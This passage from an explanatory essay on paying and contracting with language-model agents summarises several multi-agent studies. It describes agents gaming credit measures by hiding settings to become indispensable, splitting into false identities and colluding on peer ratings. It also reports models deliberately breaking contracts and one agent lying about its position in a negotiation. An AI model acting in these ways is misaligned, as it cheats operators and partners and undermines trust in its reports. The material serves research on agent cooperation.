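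This works only if the audit is accurate, the agent cannot tell which jobs the principal will audit, and the owner accepts irregular pay. The second condition is easy to violate by accident. For example, if audited jobs run in a special test environment, an agent can learn to work carefully only there.

### Making other agents depend on it

A measure that compares results with and without an agent rewards it for being hard to replace. The server-writer could keep essential settings in its private notes, or use a file format that no other agent can read. Removing it halfway through the job would then give a measured contribution of 0.9, even if replacing it with a smaller model from the start would have given only 0.15.

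The operator can measure the smaller figure by choosing at random, before each job, whether the server-writer or its replacement takes part, then comparing the results over many jobs. The server-writer cannot have hidden anything in a job it never joined. With 50 jobs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so a contribution of 0.15 is only just distinguishable from zero. With 200 of each kind, the standard error is about 0.04.

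The comparison assumes that the jobs are similar and that each starts from scratch. If they all add to the same shop, the settings that the server-writer hid last month will still cause problems for its replacement. The operator also has to accept worse results on some jobs to learn how much worse they are.

### Splitting into several identities

An owner can sometimes increase its share by registering one agent as two. Suppose a task is worth 1 and needs both a server-writer and a page-writer, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the server-writer's owner registers it as two agents that each write an indispensable half of the server, the task needs three agents, each with a Shapley value of 1/3. The owner then gets 2/3 for the same work.

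An owner can also increase its reward by duplicating work. If one of the two fault searchers registers a copy that repeats its search, the chance of success stays at 0.8, but the owner's combined Shapley value rises from 0.40 to 0.43. Under equal division, its total would rise from 0.40 to 0.53. If rewards equalled marginal contributions, the searcher and its copy would both get zero, but the server's owner could split the server in half and receive the full value of the task twice.

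The remedy is to calculate credit per owner rather than per agent, and to count any sub-agent as part of the agent that started it. This is easy for an operator that launches every agent itself. In an open market, someone has to verify who owns what, and as Hadfield and Koh point out, nobody has built an identity system for agents that does this. A registration fee for each agent discourages large numbers of false identities, but it also excludes small suppliers, and an owner will still pay it if the extra share is worth more.

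### Agreeing to praise each other

Agents know a lot about one another's work, so an operator might ask them to rate it. Suppose each of three agents divides 100 points between the other two, and the points determine their shares of the reward. If all three contributed equally and rate honestly, each receives 100 points. If the agents writing the server and the page give each other all their points, while the agent finding faults splits its points evenly, the first two receive 150 each and the third receives none.

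*Peer prediction* is a family of scoring rules that reward reviewers for informative reports when nobody knows the right answer. In a simple version, two reviewers rate many pieces of work as good or bad. Each earns a point when they agree about a piece, and loses a point when one reviewer's rating of a randomly chosen piece matches the other's rating of a different one. Suppose half the work is good and each reviewer independently judges a piece correctly 80% of the time.

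| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same piece | Agreement on different pieces | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Call everything good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rate at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Call a piece good if its file has an even number of lines | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Blanket praise earns nothing, and if each point is worth 0.5, honest reviewing covers a checking cost of 0.09. The rule's weakness is that reviewers can score almost three times as much as honest ones, without checking anything, by coordinating on something irrelevant but easy to see. The last row shows this, assuming that half the files have an even number of lines.

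The rule therefore assumes that reviewers' ratings agree only because of the quality of the work. That may hold for people who never meet, but agents that share a message board can arrange a signal to coordinate their ratings. Two copies of one model may not need a signal. If both tend to rate long pages highly, their ratings will agree, and the operator will reward them for a shared bias. Auditing a sample of the ratings can expose this, provided the auditor does not share the bias.

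## Whether language-model agents agree to such rules and keep them

Even a rule that depends only on easily observed facts fails if agents reject it, misunderstand it or break it. The formal-contracts theorem assumes that agents foresee the consequences of every contract and cannot escape one they have signed, and the experiments that accompanied it used small trained networks. Researchers have since asked language models to write and sign contracts themselves. The models usually reach an agreement, but they are less reliable at choosing good terms, and they often break unenforced agreements.

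### Contracts that agents write and vote on

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, telling each model to maximise its own points. One is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the example in which two agents decide whether to test their code. In a public goods game, each of three agents either keeps 1 point or contributes it, which gives all three agents 0.5 points each. In a trust game, one agent decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a price from $2 to $5 and both receive the lower one, but if the prices differ, the agent that named the higher price also pays the other $2.

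The researchers added one mechanism at a time to these games. For contracts, it worked as follows.

1. Each agent proposes a contract that moves points between the agents depending on their actions.
2. The agents vote for every proposal they approve of, and the one with the most votes wins.
3. Each agent accepts or refuses the winning contract.
4. The agents play, and the program makes the payments if they all accepted.

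Under mediation, the agents propose and vote on a plan for a third party, and each agent can then let that party choose an action for it. Under repetition, the same agents play again with probability 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, they meet new partners each round and see those partners' records.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation. With each mechanism, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can achieve any outcome that every agent strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, this also requires that further rounds be likely enough. The result is weaker than the formal-contracts theorem because bad equilibria remain. An agent that expects the others to refuse every contract gains nothing by accepting one, so all the agents may refuse and defect.

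The theorem gives no reason to prefer one mechanism to another, but the models did much better with some than with others. In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score of the six models | Score after selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.227 | – |
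| Reputation, the partner's own record only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts did better than mediation, although the margins of error overlap (0.037 for contracts and 0.082 for mediation). In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts work well because they make the changed incentives explicit, whereas an agent that reads a partner's history has to infer how the partner will act. He cautions that the experiment compares particular versions of each mechanism. Reputation might do better, for instance, if the agents could first agree on how to interpret a bad record.

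The conditions for contracts were close to ideal. The program observed every action perfectly and transferred the points itself, so no agent could hide a defection or withhold points it owed. The score of 0.801 therefore shows how well these models can draft and use a contract, but is not evidence about teams whose members can hide their effort.

### What weaker models do with contracts

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users switch to models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With contracts, mediation or repetition, it removes models that use the mechanism badly, and almost all of the remaining population cooperates. The scores near 1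 show that cooperating earns more than defecting among these six models, but they don't show that a weak model can be taught to cooperate, because no model learns during the simulation.

Before selection, the models' scores differed widely. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off scored 1.138, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557 and GPT-4o scored 0.450. A score as high as Gemini's is possible because a contract can move points from one agent to another. Tewolde and colleagues attribute Claude's low score partly to its being too generous to agents that sometimes defected.

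GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B also had trouble in an easier game called the stag hunt. In this game, an agent does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, so the agents only need to coordinate. Contracts were the only mechanism under which these models failed to solve it, perhaps because a contract gave them more to reason about than the game itself did. In other games, GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

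A team needs only one good proposal, so not every member has to draft well. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time, and the agents accepted the winning contract even more often. Draft quality varied by game. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, where the two agents have different roles, Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50–67% for the other models. An operator with a mixed team could reasonably have its strongest model draft the contract and the others only accept or refuse it.

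### Promises to pay for a partner's moves

In the *CoopEval* games, agents act once and the program settles the payments immediately, but in real projects one agent often helps first and gets its return later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a board game built around this delay. Two agents cross a board of 16 squares and give up a chip of the right colour for each square they enter. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left; otherwise it scores nothing.

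In the main version, agents cannot swap chips directly. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and they can break these promises. Before play starts, they may also negotiate a contract in one of three forms.

- **Terms in code:** the contract lists squares, and a program transfers a chip when an agent enters one of them. An agent that cannot supply a promised chip scores zero.
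- **Natural language:** the program keeps the whole negotiation, and a language model acting as judge reads it at each move to decide whether the agreement covers that move.
- **Points:** an agent that reaches the goal gives the other an agreed number of points, up to 20.

Wyse and colleagues told six models from 2025 to be selfish and had each one play against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

| Contract | Both agents reach the goal | Joint reward as a share of the maximum |
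|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% |
| Points | 62% | 78% |
| Natural language | 57% | 75% |
| Terms in code | 79% | 89% |

Contracts make little difference on boards where each agent can reach the goal alone. On boards where each agent needs two chips from its partner, both agents finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a contract written in code and 46% with one written in natural language.

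Contracts matter most when partners are unreliable. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 broke only 1% of their promises to each other, while copies of Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. Qwen-3-30B also played GPT-4.1 on boards where each needed the other and Qwen moved first. Qwen used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and kept only 6 of its 102 promises, averaging 51.5 points to GPT-4.1's 3.2. When the terms were written in code, both agents did better, with Qwen averaging 65.2 points and GPT-4.1 averaging 48.5.

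### When only one agent needs help

Half of the boards are asymmetric. The red agent can reach the goal alone, but the blue agent needs at least one red chip. Suppose the blue agent needs exactly one and both agents can take six-move routes.

| | Red agent | Blue agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Red gives one chip | 65 | 75 | 140 |
| Red gives one chip and Blue pays 18 points | 83 | 57 | 140 |

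A selfish red agent should refuse to give the chip away, since it would lose 5 points. If it receives more than 5 points in return, both agents are better off. In one such negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the red agent first asked for 20 points, and they agreed on 18.

However, deals that benefited both sides were rare. On asymmetric boards without a contract, no model ever left both agents better off than they would have been alone. Both agents gained on 10% of asymmetric boards with points contracts, 9% with natural-language contracts and 6% with contracts written in code. The 10% figure may be so low because a points contract does not deliver the chip, so the agents still had to arrange the help during play.

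Contracts written in code raised the blue agent's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change the red agent's. In 49% of these contracts, each agent supplied the chips for the same number of the other's moves. In an even exchange, the red agent gives up as many chips as it saves, so it gains only if the contract also opens a shorter route. The agents seem to have agreed on equal numbers without checking whether the red agent, the stronger side, gained anything.

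Under the formal-contracts theorem, the agent that proposes gets nearly all the gains. In CT-Bench, the red agent always opened the negotiation, but the blue agent could make counter-offers. With points contracts, opening gave the red agent about 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where neither side was stronger. On asymmetric boards, GPT-4.1 as the red agent negotiated a net 12.9 points when the agents could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when they could not.

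### Agreements that nobody enforces

Sometimes no court or program enforces an agreement, and each party must rely on the other to keep it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with a simulated caterer and its customer. The two negotiate prices, weekly deliveries and a payment schedule in ordinary language, then carry out the contract without being able to renegotiate it. The contract runs for 11 weeks, which alternate between payment and production, beginning and ending with a payment. Only the caterer can see when ingredient prices change or when ingredients spoil or fail to arrive.

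Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. About 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a deal. When supplies were predictable, every pairing produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two most unpredictable environments, only three of the nine pairings did so in one and seven in the other.

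The models almost never wrote contingency clauses, such as a rule that a missed delivery carries over to the next week or reduces the next payment. Such clauses could have improved the contracts in the unpredictable environments. When a line in the prompt suggested them, the models added them. The contracts still became hardly any more complete or easier to keep, so a contingency clause also has to fit the risk to be useful.

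A simple program that starts with high demands and gradually lowers them reached better contracts than the models did. But Sajja and colleagues compare the models' average results with the best contracts the program reached under many different settings, which favours the program.

To test whether the models keep agreements, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts and partners controlled by a program. In the table, the models are caterers, and the partner is a customer that pays on schedule unless the caterer breaks the contract.

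| Caterer | Games in which it broke the contract | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.70 |
| A program that tries to comply | 2.8% | $49.00 |

Claude and Sol earned more than the complying program only because they broke contracts. If they had earned nothing in the weeks they were in breach, their profits would have been about $41 and $45. In one game, Claude delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped delivering.

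When Sol was the customer, it broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived and the caterer had nothing left to withhold. If the customer paid for the last delivery in advance, the caterer could keep the money and not deliver. Whichever side acts last can gain by breaking the contract, unless it cares about later deals or a third party holds a deposit from it that is larger than the gain.

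The models broke contracts about as often when a competent caterer could keep them 95% of the time as when it could do so only 55% of the time, so difficulty does not explain these breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, aided by a language model, classed 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56% of caterers', so many of the caterers' breaches may have come from bad luck or poor planning.

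### What an instruction changes

All these models had instructions to maximise their own payoff, so their breaches, like the choices in Malenfant's game, do not show that they are selfish by default. Sajja and colleagues then added one instruction at a time. Telling the model to avoid breaking the contract first, and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to, greatly reduced breaches. So did telling it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner after a breach, even though each agent played only once. These instructions lowered the share of games with a breach to between 3% and 13%, depending on the model and role. Telling the model to plan ahead and consider several possible outcomes, without mentioning keeping the contract, had no significant effect.

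The improvement cost the agents money. With both instructions, customers' payoffs fell towards the complying program's payoff, and caterers' profits fell well below it. An owner who compares prompts by profit alone would therefore remove the sentence that makes its agent trustworthy. The owner has a reason to leave that sentence in only if other parties can find out which agents keep agreements, or if breaking an agreement costs more than it brings in.

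The models were harder to exploit than their own conduct might suggest, because they usually stopped keeping their side of the deal when the partner never paid or never delivered. Among the models acting as caterer, Claude was the slowest to react and lost an average of $19.60 before it gave up on a customer that paid nothing.

### A market with hostile agents

In *CoopEval*, the agents agree on one contract and then play. An open market may need a new contract for every trade, and some participants may want to do harm. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market with 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent makes one of three goods and benefits only from consuming the other two, so it has to trade. An agent that receives goods can refuse to deliver its own in return. After 50 rounds, the researchers began adding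 agents programmed to always cheat, and by round 151 there were 16 of them.

The table shows the average agent's total utility, excluding the hostile agents.

| Mechanism added to free communication | Rounds 1–50, no hostile agents | Rounds 151–200, 16 hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
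| Regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a fine for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Contracts were the best mechanism in *CoopEval*, but here they did worse than communication alone. The gap appeared before any hostile agents arrived, so it was not caused by failing to stop them. In the last 50 rounds, when hostile agents made up almost half the market, the contract market did slightly better than the market with no mechanism.

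Ng and Shen blame the effort and mistrust involved in contracting. Agents could trade without a contract, but a contract took several steps to propose, review and sign. Agents rejected about 30% of the proposed contracts or let them expire, and they breached 21% of those that came due. The fine for a breach was 6 points whatever the size of the deal, so an agent that did not receive three units worth 9 points to it was still 3 points short after compensation.

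The mediator required a single decision. If both agents handed a trade over to it, both deliveries took place and neither agent could cheat. The program in *CoopEval* also left agents no way to avoid paying, whereas these contracts allowed agents to breach them and imposed a fine afterwards. The two results are therefore compatible, and both favour arrangements that carry out agreements automatically and require little of the agents.

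The researchers also attacked the mediated market with hostile agents that were themselves language models. The most damaging version sent misleading messages about other traders and made offers it did not intend to honour. The honest agents' total was 13% lower against this version than against the simple cheats, but trading remained worthwhile throughout.

The ranking is tentative because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. In one run, a weak attack appeared to raise honest agents' utility by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest the attackers added useful trade, but chance could also explain the increase. If chance can change a single run's result that much, it could also explain the 7% gap between contracts and communication alone.

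### Code or natural language

An operator who wants agents to keep a rule must also decide what form to write it in.

| | Code | Natural language |
|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Amounts, dates and events that a program can read | Also standards such as "a careful review" |
| How it goes wrong | The program carries out a mistaken term exactly as written | Agents or the judge think a clause covers more or less than it does |
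| How to enforce it | Automatically, for anything the program controls | Through a judge that interprets the agreement each time |

Natural language can express more than a fixed format, but agents do not necessarily take advantage of this. In the catering study, a language model translated the agreements into prices, quantities, payment dates and four kinds of contingency clause. Sajja and colleagues checked the translations by hand and found that all the final agreements fitted this format. However, the agents had been told to state the core terms explicitly, and catering terms are easy to quantify. In the web shop, a program can verify that the fault-finder opened every file, but not that it read them carefully. A rule in natural language can require careful reading, but whoever enforces it still has to judge from a log how carefully the agent read.

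In CT-Bench, natural-language contracts did worse than contracts in code, apparently because the agents believed that their conversation had settled more than it had. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game on boards where the agents needed four chips from each other, so they had to arrange the rest during play. They proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game with code but only 1.4 with natural language. When agents declined further help, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time under natural language and 74% under code. Misreading by the judge was apparently not the cause. Only three of the 1,155 moves that the judge approved fell outside the agreement, because it had confused neighbouring squares, though this check would not reveal moves that it wrongly refused.

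However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code. In the code version, a language model summarised the negotiation as a list of squares, and both agents had to confirm the list before it took effect. The natural-language version had no such step. A short written summary that both sides confirm might produce much of the same benefit without code.

Confirmation does not catch every mistake, and code enforces the agreed terms even when an agent signed because of an error. In one negotiation that Wyse and colleagues reproduce, the blue agent falsely claimed that it could reach the goal alone, when each agent on that board needed the other. The red agent accepted the claim and offered an extra green chip to close the deal. The program then enforced that term like the others.

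Enforcement also depends on who controls what the contract promises. A program can move chips, tokens or money in escrow, but it can't make a supplier write good pages, so it can only tie payment to some measurement of that work. A contract in natural language can be just as binding as code if a program acts on the judge's decision, as in CT-Bench. It takes more work to enforce, because the judge has to reread the agreement for each new case. The judge may also have the biases that affect language models as graders.

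Agents can also combine the two forms. They could negotiate in natural language, have a model translate the countable terms into code, and have a named judge rule on the remaining duties. Before signing, they could run the code on a few sample situations to see what each would receive. If the page-writer would lose its tokens when the test server is down, the agents could correct the rule before it took effect.
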